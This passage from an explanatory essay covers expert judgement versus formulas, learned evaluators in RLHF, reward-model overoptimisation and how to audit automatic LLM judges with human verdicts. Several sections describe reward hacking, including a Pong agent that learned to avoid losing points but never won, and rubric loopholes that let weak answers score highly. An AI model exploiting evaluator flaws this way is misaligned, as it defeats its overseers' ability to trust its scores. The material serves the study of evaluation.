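C = G·R_e/√(1 − R_e²) × √((1 − R_s)/(1 + R_s))

Meehl gave a well-known example of how a positive C might arise. A formula predicts, from a professor's habits, that he will go to the cinema on Friday. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But judges find many facts that seem as decisive as a broken leg and aren't. A recruiter, for example, may decide that one applicant's unusual career matters more than her test scores. Kuncel and colleagues argue that such adjustments usually make the prediction worse, though they agree that a low R_s is not a fault in itself,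 since the adjustments could improve the prediction.

### How much judges see beyond the recorded cues

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these statistics for 259 tasks, covering almost 320,000 judgements. (The version published in 2008 analyses 249 tasks.) The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and their copies' was 0.64. The mean of C was only 0.05. If the other three quantities were at their averages, a judge would need a C of about 0.35 to match her copy.

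The low average for C is weaker evidence against intuition than it looks, because part of it is an assumption. Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for the many laboratory papers that didn't report C. This was reasonable, because when an experimenter generates an outcome from three cues and some random numbers, there is nothing else for a judge to notice. But about four fifths of the tasks came from laboratories, and we can learn little from them about a doctor who can see that a patient is grey in the face.

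The averages for different kinds of task support this doubt.

| | Judges' accuracy | Copies' accuracy | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Experts | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Experimenter supplied the cues | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Judges had to find or assess the cues themselves | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

By the same equation, experts would need about 0.23 to match their copies, and they achieved 0.17, so the copies' lead almost vanishes. (Experts were no worse than novices once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between the two groups' tasks.) In tasks with more than three cues, judges also did better when they had to find or assess the cues themselves, with an accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for judges who were given the values. Different people did different tasks in these studies, so finding the cues may not have caused the improvement. But somebody who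 walks round a flat is in a better position to judge it than somebody who reads six numbers about it, and most of the evidence for formulas comes from studies of the second kind of judge.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers 52 tasks that resemble real decisions, excluding those in which the judges received feedback. "Bootstrapping" here means replacing a judge with a formula that copies her judgements. The formulas' accuracy was higher than the judges' by 0.07 on average, by 0.12 for novices and by 0.03 for experts, though the margin of error for experts includes zero.

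They report that copies were more accurate in 42 of the 52 tasks. In their list of results, the copy was more accurate in 35 tasks, the judge was more accurate in 11, and the difference was 0.00 in 6, so the 42 seems to include ties. Four of the ties come from one study of weather forecasters predicting temperature and rainfall. The judges who beat their copies included clinicians estimating IQ from inkblots, polygraph interpreters looking for liars, and managers predicting which life-insurance salesmen would succeed.

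A formula that copies an expert seems usually to be at least as accurate as the expert, and often slightly more accurate. In employee selection, the larger gains came from formulas with better weights than the expert's, and finding those weights requires a record of outcomes.

### How much one judge varies

The copy's advantage depends on R_s, which averaged 0.80 in the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth collected. R_s falls when a judge departs from her usual rule, whether because she has noticed something or because she is tired, rushed or has just seen a much worse case. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to show her the same case twice without her recognising it.

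In a 2016 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Kahneman and three co-authors cite two such experiments. Pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy results twice, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.61. Software developers estimated how long the same task would take on two separate days, and their estimates differed by 71% on average.

Suppose a judge uses a perfectly linear rule but is as noisy as those pathologists. Her verdicts would correlate with her own rule at √0.61, or 0.78. This is almost exactly the average R_s, so noise of that size could explain the average even if the judges had no insight beyond a linear rule. The pathologists are only one group, so this doesn't prove that noise is the cause, but it explains how intelligent people can be less accurate than formulas that copy their judgement.

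Noise also limits the benefit of a judge's insight. If a judge notices something real about one applicant but adjusts the next five arbitrarily, the arbitrary adjustments obscure the good one and C stays near zero.

### When the person's own preference is the standard

All these studies need an outcome that doesn't depend on the judge's opinion at the time. The flat buyer has no such outcome, because the standard is the buyer's own preference.

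When there is an outcome to check against, a formula can improve on a judge by applying her rule more consistently and by correcting her weights. Here the judge's own preferences are the standard, so a formula can improve on her only by being more consistent. If a buyer cares twice as much about light as about floor area, a formula that weights them equally misrepresents what she wants in a flat.

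Removing the momentary noise from her ratings could still be useful. Her settled view of a flat is the average of the ratings she would give it over many visits, in different moods and weather. If her ratings on two visits correlate at 0.61, like the pathologists', a single rating correlates with her settled view at 0.78. A formula working from the listing alone would have to exceed 0.78 to represent her taste more faithfully than one visit does. She could also visit again, and the average of her two ratings would correlate with her settled view at 0.87, by the Spearman–Brown formula for averaged ratings.

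Some changes in her ratings reflect new preferences rather than noise. If she viewed an old flat last week and discovered that she loves evening sun, a formula fitted to last month's ratings would count her new preference as error.

A formula can help people apply values they already hold. Dawes recounts a case from Denver in the 1970s, when the police wanted a new bullet with more power to stop an attacker and civil-liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides were arguing about particular bullets, so Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the question into parts. Officials and residents said how much they cared about stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders, while ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each. With the three aims weighted equally, the formula identified a bullet that was better on all of them than the one the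 police were using, and the city adopted it. The formula spared people from weighing three aims in their heads while also guessing at the ballistics.

An unwritten professional standard falls somewhere between an outcome and a preference, because a formula can correct one partner's odd weights and noise but can't correct the consensus of her colleagues. There is little direct evidence on such cases. Only four of Kaufmann and Wittmann's tasks used a subjective judgement, such as another doctor's opinion, as the standard. The copies' average gain on those tasks was 0.03, with a margin of error from −0.19 to 0.25.

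### Later satisfaction as an outcome

A formula could choose a flat to suit the buyer's taste better than she can. When she visits a flat, she has to predict whether she will like living there, and people often predict such things badly.

Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied this in *Location, Location, Location* (2003), at a university that assigned students to houses by lottery. Before moving, students expected to be much happier in the desirable houses than in the undesirable ones. A year later, the two groups were almost equally happy. The students seem to have paid too much attention to features that differed between houses, such as location, and too little to their social life, which they could expect to be good almost anywhere. Because the lottery decided who lived where, the result can't be due to happier students picking better houses.

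Other people's experience may also predict our enjoyment better than our own imagination does. In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their errors were about half as large. Some of that improvement may come from learning how enjoyable such dates are in general, which doesn't help in choosing between two men. The rest may come from learning how appealing the man generally is.

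A letting agency could use the same idea. It would ask tenants a year after moving how satisfied they were, and fit a formula to the answers. Satisfaction would then be an outcome like any other, and the lens-model equation would apply, with the possibility that the buyer's weights are wrong. She might, for example, give too little weight to the journey to work. Alois Stutzer and Bruno Frey found in German survey data that people with longer commutes were less satisfied with their lives, although cheaper housing or better pay should have compensated them. (Later studies elsewhere have not always found this.)

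Psychologists disagree about how badly people predict their feelings. In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues argued that much of the apparent error comes from a mismatch between questions. Researchers ask people to predict how they will feel about an event, but later ask how they feel in general, when they may not be thinking about the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied that people still overestimate how strongly they will feel when the questions match.

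The agency would have a problem that the university's lottery avoided, because it would learn how satisfied each tenant was with the flat she chose but not how satisfied she would have been with the ones she turned down. If people who hate noise avoid busy streets, the tenants on busy streets will be the ones who don't mind it, and the formula will treat noise as harmless. And if people adapt to their homes as thoroughly as the students did, there may be little difference in satisfaction to predict.

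Satisfaction is only one consideration in choosing a flat, so even a perfect forecast of it wouldn't be enough to decide which one to buy. A buyer may take a flat she expects to like less because it is near her sick mother. If she is less satisfied a year later, as the formula predicted, that doesn't mean she chose wrongly.

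## What happens when candidates are chosen by the automatic score?

A letting agency can use a formula to measure the average quality of its flats, or to choose the best one. The formula's errors do much more harm in the second case.

Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score is quality plus independent noise, and the two correlate at 0.6, so the noise has a standard deviation of 1.33. Averaged over 100 flats, the noise shrinks to 0.13, and the agency learns the average quality quite precisely. But the flat with the highest score probably ranks first partly by luck. The top score out of 100 is on average 4.2 above the mean, but that flat's quality is on average only 1.5 above the mean.

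Most tests of automatic scores check how well the scores measure quality on answers that the scores were not used to select. In *EuroExec*, for instance, the automatic judge did not select the answers that the experts marked. The judge's agreement with the experts might have been lower on answers it had picked as the best of hundreds.

### Breeding designs by eye

Engineers used human judgement to select candidates long before language models existed. An evolutionary algorithm searches for good designs by imitating breeding. It generates candidates, scores each with a formula, combines and randomly alters the best to produce the next generation, and repeats. When nobody can write the formula, a person can score the candidates, and the method is called interactive evolutionary computation.

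In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Takagi (2001) surveys about 250 papers on the technique, which has been used for tasks ranging from music to fitting hearing aids. He traces the research to a 1986 program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that drew insect-like figures. The user picked a figure they liked, and the program drew mutated versions for them to pick from again. A later program, SBART, shows 20 abstract images at a time and makes the next 20 from the ones the user prefers.

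The user only has to recognise what she likes. Takagi points out that most people can tell good lighting from bad in a computer-generated scene but couldn't set up good lighting themselves. In one experiment, people adjusted three lights on the figure of a woman to create a particular impression, either by hand or by breeding. Breeding helped people with little or no experience. It made no significant difference to experienced designers, who already had a clear intention and could work directly towards it.

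The main limitation is that people get tired. Takagi put the usual maximum at 10 or 20 generations. Each generation also has to be small, because the user must see all the candidates on one screen or, if they are sounds, remember them. A run of 20 generations with 20 images each gives only 400 judgements.

One remedy is to train an evaluator on the user's ratings so far, so that she judges only some of the new candidates herself. Takagi counted 16 papers on predicting users' ratings. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, later tried such an evaluator on the design of a microscopic resonator. But this approach brings back some of the original difficulty, because one reason for involving a person was that, in Takagi's view, her preferences are hard to model perfectly.

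### Training an evaluator from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a learned evaluator to train AI behaviour. Others had tried the basic approach on simpler tasks. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and gradually adopts those that raise its score. This can take thousands of hours of practice, far too much for anyone to watch, so the researchers trained an evaluator to do most of the scoring:

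1. The system acts, and a program selects pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person says which clip in each pair is better. She can also call them equal or say that she can't compare them.
3. The program trains a neural network to score clips so that the differences between scores predict her choices, using the Bradley–Terry model. It allows for a 10% chance that she answers at random.
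4. The system practises to raise its predicted score, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

These steps run at the same time, so the person keeps judging behaviour that earlier versions of the evaluator helped to produce.

Each comparison took a person three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots learned to move nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. With 5,500 comparisons, the results on Atari video games were mixed. The system never got past the first level of Q*bert, but in the racing game Enduro it did better than a comparable system trained on the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car.

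In the most interesting task, the researchers used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They could recognise a good backflip, but no formula existed for scoring one, and it was unclear how to write one.

### Ten good judgements or a hundred weak ones

Whether a learned evaluator is worth using for selection depends on how accurate it is and how many more candidates it can judge than a human can. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 candidates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is on average 2.51 above. A perfect human judge would always pick the best candidate. An automatic score that correlates with quality at 0.6 would pick a candidate from the 100 that is on average 0.6 × 2.51 = 1.51 standard deviations above the mean, which is nearly as good as a perfect human judge's choice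 from 10.

Combining the automatic score with human judgement works much better than using either alone. The score can shortlist 10 of the 100 candidates, and a person can then choose from those.

| Method | Human judgements | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| A person judges 10 random candidates | 10 | 1.54 |
| The score chooses from 100 | 0 | 1.51 |
| The score shortlists 10 of 100 and a person chooses | 10 | 2.3 |
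| A person judges all 100 | 100 | 2.51 |

The two-stage method achieves more than 90% of what a person could by judging everything, with a tenth of the human effort. If the flat buyer used such a score to choose ten of the 500 listings to visit, her favourite would average 2.7, compared with 3.0 if she visited all 500.

The score is much less useful for the final choice. Among the shortlisted candidates, which all have high scores, its correlation with quality is only about 0.3.

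A larger pool can't easily make up for a weaker score. Matching a perfect judge's choice from ten candidates takes about 570 candidates if the score's correlation with true quality is 0.5, about 10,000 if it is 0.4, and about four million if it is 0.3. The numbers are this large because the expected quality of the best of n candidates improves only roughly as √(2 log n), which grows very slowly.

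Evaluators built from very few human ratings can fall in this range. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, combine existing formulas with criteria written by a language model, and weight them using fewer than 100 human ratings. On a task of simplifying sentences, one version had a Kendall's tau of 0.32 with people's ratings. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, that is a correlation of about 0.48, and the evaluator would need to choose from nearly 1,000 candidates to match ten perfect judgements. (Its results also depended on the language model. On travel plans, tau was 0.37 with one model and −0.03 with another.)

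People are imperfect judges, which makes the comparison more favourable to the automatic score. If a buyer's impression from a single visit correlates with her settled view at 0.78, the listing she chooses from ten visits averages only 1.20 standard deviations above the mean. A score that correlates at 0.6 could match that by choosing from fewer than 30 listings.

### When the highest scores are the wrong ones

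This arithmetic assumes that the score is about as reliable at the top as everywhere else. Suppose instead that one listing in a hundred uses a trick photograph, which gives it a score 5 standard deviations above the mean whatever the flat is like. The score's correlation with quality across all listings falls only from 0.6 to 0.53. But whenever the pool contains a trick listing, that listing is chosen, and its expected quality is only that of an average flat.

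| Listings in the pool | Chance of at least one trick listing | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.84 |
| 25 | 22% | 0.92 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.55 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.01 |

As the pool grows, the winning listing's score keeps rising, but its true quality peaks at a pool of about 25 listings and then falls almost to the average, an effect called overoptimisation. Nobody would have predicted this from the correlation, because it describes all the listings and hardly depends on the few that can win.

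A person who makes the final choice prevents most of the damage. In a shortlist of ten from 500 listings, about five would be trick listings. The buyer would waste those visits, but her favourite would still average roughly 2.5. But with 5,000 listings, trick listings would fill all ten places, and she would do no better than if she had picked ten flats at random.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, studied a more general version of the problem. They calculated what happens when an evaluator ranks most of a language model's answers correctly but reverses the order of the best ones. The results are still reasonably good under light selection but collapse under strong selection. By contrast, an evaluator that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly gets close to the best possible result under moderately strong selection.

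More agents will also use the wide-angle trick once they notice that it brings viewings. If a fifth of listings use it, the listing that the score selects from only ten averages 0.10. Even if the agency tested its formula carefully last year, it used last year's photographs, fewer of which may have been taken with a wide-angle lens.

Reinforcement learning changes the candidates in much the same way, although no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training favours any behaviour that scores highly, including behaviour that was missing from the evaluator's training data and that it scores wrongly. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies.

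### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as selection becomes stronger. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large evaluator with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and treated its scores as the truth. It compared 100,000 pairs of written answers, and they used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller evaluators with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers using the small evaluators and checked them with the large one.

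They selected in two ways. In best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the small evaluator picks one. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes to produce answers with higher scores. For each method, they found a curve that fitted the true quality R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 10 answers gives a d of about 1.2 and choosing from 1,000 gives about 2.4. The constants α and β depend on the evaluator. Roughly, α is how much quality improves at first, and β is how quickly the improvement wears off.

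True quality peaks where the slope of each curve is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers, with a quality of 1. At 60,000 answers, quality is down to 0.66. Halving β would double the peak quality, but reaching it would take about 24 million answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then passed a fairly demanding test by predicting the results for up to 60,000.

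Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the evaluator's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the evaluator may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. If the score were quality plus normally distributed noise, as in the letting agency's formula, a higher score would always mean higher expected quality, although the gain would be smaller than the score suggested.

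The paper gives the example of a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? From 10 answers, a small evaluator picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes. It scored this much higher than the sponge, but a large evaluator, used in place of human judges, scored it much lower. From 30,000, the small evaluator picked a claim about potholes. The large evaluator rated this slightly above the sponge, so it also got the riddle wrong.

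Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate evaluator, in methods that adjust a language model directly to fit people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted the results of these methods. Correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

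### Larger evaluators and more comparisons

In the 2022 experiments, β fell smoothly as evaluators got larger, and selection could go further before quality declined. More training data also helped, but evaluators of every size performed close to chance until they were trained on about 2,000 comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of the number of comparisons. They used a model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges to produce up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained evaluators with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. Each evaluator chose from up to 8,192 answers. The highest true quality that selection could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, raising this peak by about 40% requires squaring the number of comparisons, for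 example from 1,000 to a million.

The pattern held for all three evaluator sizes, even when random noise reversed a third of the comparisons. The exact form is less certain, because for the smallest evaluator a logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm. On either curve, the benefit of further comparisons shrinks quickly, much as the best of n candidates improves more slowly as n grows. Aouad and colleagues make the same connection, likening training against an evaluator to using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a bell curve.

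They also advise increasing the strength of selection with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In best-of-n, this means the number of candidates can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

### Written rubrics

A rubric breaks quality into written criteria with weights, like the checklists in *EuroExec*. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) claims that this structure resists gaming even without an additional training objective.

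*Chasing the Tail* offers some support for rubrics, as long as they keep being improved. A language model wrote a rubric for each task, then compared pairs of excellent answers and added criteria that distinguished them. The researchers trained a small model on the rubric scores and compared its answers with those of a stronger model. On health questions, the small model won 21.7% of comparisons when trained on the initial rubrics and 34.4% when trained on the refined ones. On finance, it won 37.2% and 49.6%, respectively. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that refinement also reduced overoptimisation in longer training runs.

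GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so part of the improvement could reflect that model's preferences. However, scores also rose on two benchmarks with criteria curated by experts, from 0.30 to 0.35 in health and from 0.27 to 0.30 in finance.

The survey's stronger claim looks wrong. *CARE* (2026) explains that an answer can get a high rubric score without being good if a criterion has a loophole or if the rubric has no criterion for a new kind of bad answer. It proposes updating the rubrics during training as such answers appear. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) cites earlier work in which the grader used in training and a stronger judge came to disagree. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) deducts points for very long answers whenever it trains on a rubric judge's scores, so the researchers evidently don't trust the rubric to discourage length.

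A rubric does have the advantage that people can read it. If answers begin to score well because of a loophole, someone can find the criterion that allows it and rewrite it, which is much harder to do with a neural network's parameters.

### Fresh labels

The remaining option is to ask people for new comparisons as the candidates change, and retrain the evaluator on them. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new evaluator each round, true quality should be βd log k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and the formula must fail once the rounds become short enough.

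Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds. Overoptimisation generally fell from one round to the next, but for most versions of the method the gains shrank after the third, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new evaluator on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. The model that wrote the answers had 410 million parameters and the evaluators had at most 160 million. These are tiny by current standards, so the best number of rounds may be different for larger models.

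All of these experiments from 2025 and 2026 used a model in place of human judges, even when they were studying fresh human feedback. This probably makes selection look safer than it is, because the evaluator and the model replacing the judges may share a bias, such as overrating confident answers. A developer therefore can't use the published curves to decide how many candidates she can safely choose from. She would need people to judge the winners from pools of, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, and find the size beyond which the winners stop getting better verdicts.

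## How should a fixed budget be divided between automatic and human judgements?

A company whose software drafts client reports may want to know what share of the drafts its partners would accept. Overoptimisation isn't a concern, because the company is estimating an average rather than choosing the best draft. But the automatic judge may be too lenient overall, and scoring more drafts with it won't correct that. Partners have to read some of the drafts to measure this bias, and a partner's verdict may cost a hundred times as much as an automatic one.

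### Correcting for false passes and false failures

Suppose the judge passes 70% of the drafts. The company knows from earlier comparisons that the judge passes 90% of good drafts (those a partner would accept) and 30% of bad ones. If t is the true share of good drafts, then

0.90t + 0.30(1 − t) = 0.70

and t = (0.70 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 67%.

The uncorrected figure was only 3 points too high because the judge's errors nearly cancelled. In every 100 drafts, it passed about ten bad ones and failed about seven good ones. The errors would not cancel with weaker software. If only 20% of drafts were good, the same judge would pass 42% of all drafts.

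Epidemiologists use this correction for imperfect medical tests and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) points out that any error in the two pass rates carries over into the result. For instance, if the judge really passes 40% of bad drafts, the true share is 60%, not 67%.

With few human verdicts, the correction can give a less precise estimate than using no automatic judge. Suppose partners have read 60 random drafts, 40 good and 20 bad, and the company uses these to estimate how often the judge passes good drafts and how often it passes bad ones. Even with unlimited automatic verdicts, the corrected share has a standard error (roughly, its typical error) of 7.8 percentage points. If the company ignored the judge and reported the share of the 60 drafts that partners accepted, the standard error would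 be 6.1 points. The correction uses the partners' verdicts only to learn about the judge, although they are also direct evidence of the share of drafts that are good. Using them for both purposes can reduce the standard error to about 4.8 points.

Shen and colleagues do this by estimating the true share and both pass rates together, choosing the values that make all the human and automatic verdicts most probable. They also keep each pass rate within a range that the human verdicts make plausible, which reduces noise but introduces some bias if the range is wrong. They report an average squared error up to about 9% lower than other methods that treat all cases alike. A version that also groups cases by the judge's confidence does up to about 30% better than the best competing method. The gains are largest when human verdicts are scarce.

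Pass rates from old drafts may also be wrong for new ones, so the company should measure the judge's errors on the current drafts.

### Audit samples

An audit sample is a randomly chosen part of the cases that people judge as well. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, use one to correct the automatic average:

1. The automatic judge scores every case.
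2. People judge a random fraction p of the cases.
3. The average difference between the human and automatic verdicts on those cases is added to the automatic average.

Suppose the judge passes 700 of 1,000 drafts, and partners read 100 chosen at random. They reject ten that the judge passed and accept seven that it failed, so their acceptance rate on this sample is 3 points lower than the judge's. Subtracting 3 points from the judge's overall pass rate of 70% gives a corrected estimate of 67%.

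This correction doesn't require separate estimates of the two pass rates. It is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as the sample is random. It may be biased if partners read only the drafts that arrive on quiet afternoons.

It still contains noise. For T cases, with H for the human verdict and G for the automatic one,

average squared error = [Var(H) + MSE × (1/p − 1)]/T

Var(H) is the variance of the human verdicts, and MSE is the average squared difference between H and G. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, MSE is the share of cases on which the judge and a person disagree. The Var(H) term would remain even if people judged all T cases, because those cases are only a sample of what the software might write. The MSE term is the extra error from having people judge only some of those cases.

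If a human verdict costs c_h and an automatic one c_g, the total cost is T(p·c_h + c_g). A smaller audit leaves more money for scoring extra cases, but each audited difference then has to represent more cases. The error for a given budget is lowest when

p = √[(c_g/c_h) × MSE/(Var(H) − MSE)]

So people should judge a larger share when the automatic judge is less accurate, and a smaller share when it is cheaper.

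The formula applies only if MSE is below c_h/(c_h + c_g) × Var(H). Otherwise the automatic score is not worth using in this form, and people should judge every case.

### A worked example

Suppose a human verdict costs $10 and an automatic one $0.10, and partners would accept half the drafts, so Var(H) is 0.25. If the company used only partners, 400 verdicts would cost $4,000 and give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The table shows the cheapest way to get the same precision with an automatic judge.

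| Agreement with partners | Share that partners judge | Automatic verdicts | Human verdicts | Cost | Share of human-only cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2.9% | 1,450 | 43 | $570 | 14% |
| 90% | 8.2% | 2,200 | 180 | $2,020 | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 1,680 | 336 | $3,530 | 88% |

The saving shrinks quickly as agreement falls. An automatic judge that agrees with partners 80% of the time saves only an eighth of the budget. At about 75% agreement it saves nothing, even though each of its verdicts costs a hundredth as much as a partner's.

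The company doesn't need to find the best fraction exactly. At 90% agreement, if partners judge twice or half as many cases as the formula recommends, the cost rises only from 50% to 53% of the human-only budget.

The method needs a rough idea of the agreement before it starts. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried two ways of getting one. They either borrowed the figures from a similar evaluation or used the expensive rater on the first 200 cases, which also count towards the final estimate.

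The method also needs many cases. At 90% agreement, the company has to score 2,200 drafts instead of 400, and it may not have that many. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave limited supply to future work.

Although partners disagree with one another, the company will usually estimate an average more precisely by having one partner read each draft than by having two partners read each of half as many. If two partners' marks correlate at 0.29, as the experts' did in *EuroExec*, two readings of each of 100 drafts give an average with 29% more variance than one reading of each of 200. The company should still spread the readings among several partners, because if one partner did them all, that partner's severity would bias the whole audit.

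### Rescaling the automatic score

When the judge agrees with partners 80% of the time, counting each pass as 1 overstates the chance that a partner would accept the draft. If the judge's errors are equally common in both directions, a partner would accept 80% of the drafts it passes and 20% of those it fails, so the company can score each pass as 0.8 and each failure as 0.2. This lowers the MSE from 0.20 to 0.16, the best audit fraction from 20% to 13%, and the cost of equal precision from 88% to 74% of the human-only budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues also adjust their automatic scores to match the expensive rater's verdicts.

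Even if the automatic verdicts were free, the cost would be at least 64% of the human-only budget, because partners would still have to judge enough drafts to establish how far the automatic verdicts differ from their own. With the best rescaling, the minimum cost is 1 − ρ² of the human-only budget, where ρ is the correlation between the automatic and human verdicts. At 80% agreement on evenly split verdicts, ρ is 0.6, so the minimum is 1 − 0.36, or 64%. It falls to 36% at 90% agreement and 8% at 98%.

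Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can do better than this for yes-or-no verdicts if people judge a random sample and the method uses no other information about each case.

Agreement alone can therefore be a poor guide to how much a judge will save. Suppose partners accept 95% of drafts, and a useless judge passes a random 95% without reading them. The two agree 90.5% of the time, and their overall pass rates are identical. But the correlation is zero, so the judge saves nothing. (The company can't just trust the matching pass rates, because it would need the partners' verdicts to discover that they match.)

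### Sending people the doubtful cases

The formula so far gives every draft the same chance of an audit. If the judge is much less reliable on some drafts than others, partners should read a larger share of the drafts it judges less reliably. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a draft's chance of an audit should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that draft, up to a maximum of 1.

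Suppose the judge agrees with partners on 98% of routine drafts and 82% of unusual ones, and the two kinds are equally common, so overall agreement is 90%. The disagreement rates are 2% for routine drafts and 18% for unusual ones. The square root of the second rate is three times that of the first, so unusual drafts should be three times as likely to go to a partner. At the prices above, partners would read about 3.7% of the routine drafts and 11% of the unusual ones. The cost would fall from 50% of the human-only budget to 41%.

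The calculation has to account for the drafts' unequal chances of being selected for review, so each difference that partners find counts for about 27 drafts if the draft is routine and about nine if it is unusual. Without these weights, the unusual drafts would dominate the correction and the judge would look worse than it is.

In practice, nobody knows beforehand how reliable the judge is on each draft. One option is to use the judge's stated probability, so that a draft given a 50% chance of acceptance is more likely to go to a partner than one given 99%. But a judge can be confidently wrong, and asking it again may not reveal the error, as with the answer about the house extension.

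Confident mistakes can also make the estimate very noisy. Suppose drafts that seem safe have a 1% chance of an audit, and a partner audits one and rejects it. That rejection counts 100 times, so among 2,200 drafts it lowers the estimated acceptance rate by about 4.5 points. A higher minimum chance of an audit limits how much one rejection can change the estimate, but it also reduces the saving.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on chatbot comparisons, aiming for a typical error of 5 percentage points. Choosing cases by estimated uncertainty took about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater would have needed alone. The expensive rater in that test was one of Google's Gemini models rather than a person, and the cheap one was a smaller Google model trained to imitate its verdicts. With human verdicts on whether answers were correct and supported by a document, choosing uncertain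 cases was only slightly better than choosing at random. The method often did much better when it was given the cheap rater's true errors, which nobody would have in practice, so better estimates of a judge's reliability could help considerably. Until those estimates exist, a random audit is simpler and gives most of the benefit.

### The twofold limit

Dorner and colleagues show that automatic judges save the fewest human verdicts when assessing new systems that are better than the existing ones, which is where they would be most useful. If the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the system's work is acceptable, ρ² can't exceed one half. Even unlimited free verdicts from the judge then help no more than doubling the number of human verdicts would.

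For example, suppose a system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and an automatic judge that is also right 90% of the time marks its answers. If their mistakes are independent, the judge marks nine of the ten wrong answers as wrong, but also nine of the 90 right ones, so half of the answers it marks as wrong are actually right. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth, ρ², is 0.39, so adding unlimited automatic verdicts helps at most as much as collecting 64% more human ones.

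When partners would accept only half the drafts, as in the worked example, a judge that agrees with them 90% of the time is well outside this limit and can reduce the number of human verdicts needed by up to 64%. If the software improves until partners accept 95% of its drafts, the limit applies even though the judge still agrees with them 90% of the time.

An uncorrected score can reverse the order of good systems. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Two systems also get those 80 right, and the first gets five more right while the second gets ten more. The judge accepts only answers that match its own, so it rejects these extra correct answers and accepts the systems' errors. It gives the first system 95% and the second 90%, although their true scores are 85% and 90%. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when the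 systems are right wherever the judge is right.

Dorner and colleagues measured how much an automatic judge could reduce the number of human verdicts needed on a multiple-choice test and on chatbot comparisons. The reduction was less than twofold, and often much smaller, in almost every case except when the best models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, and brought the reduction slightly above twofold for one system that was 5% less accurate than the judge. In earlier studies they cite, adding an automatic judge rarely helped more than collecting 50% more human verdicts would have.

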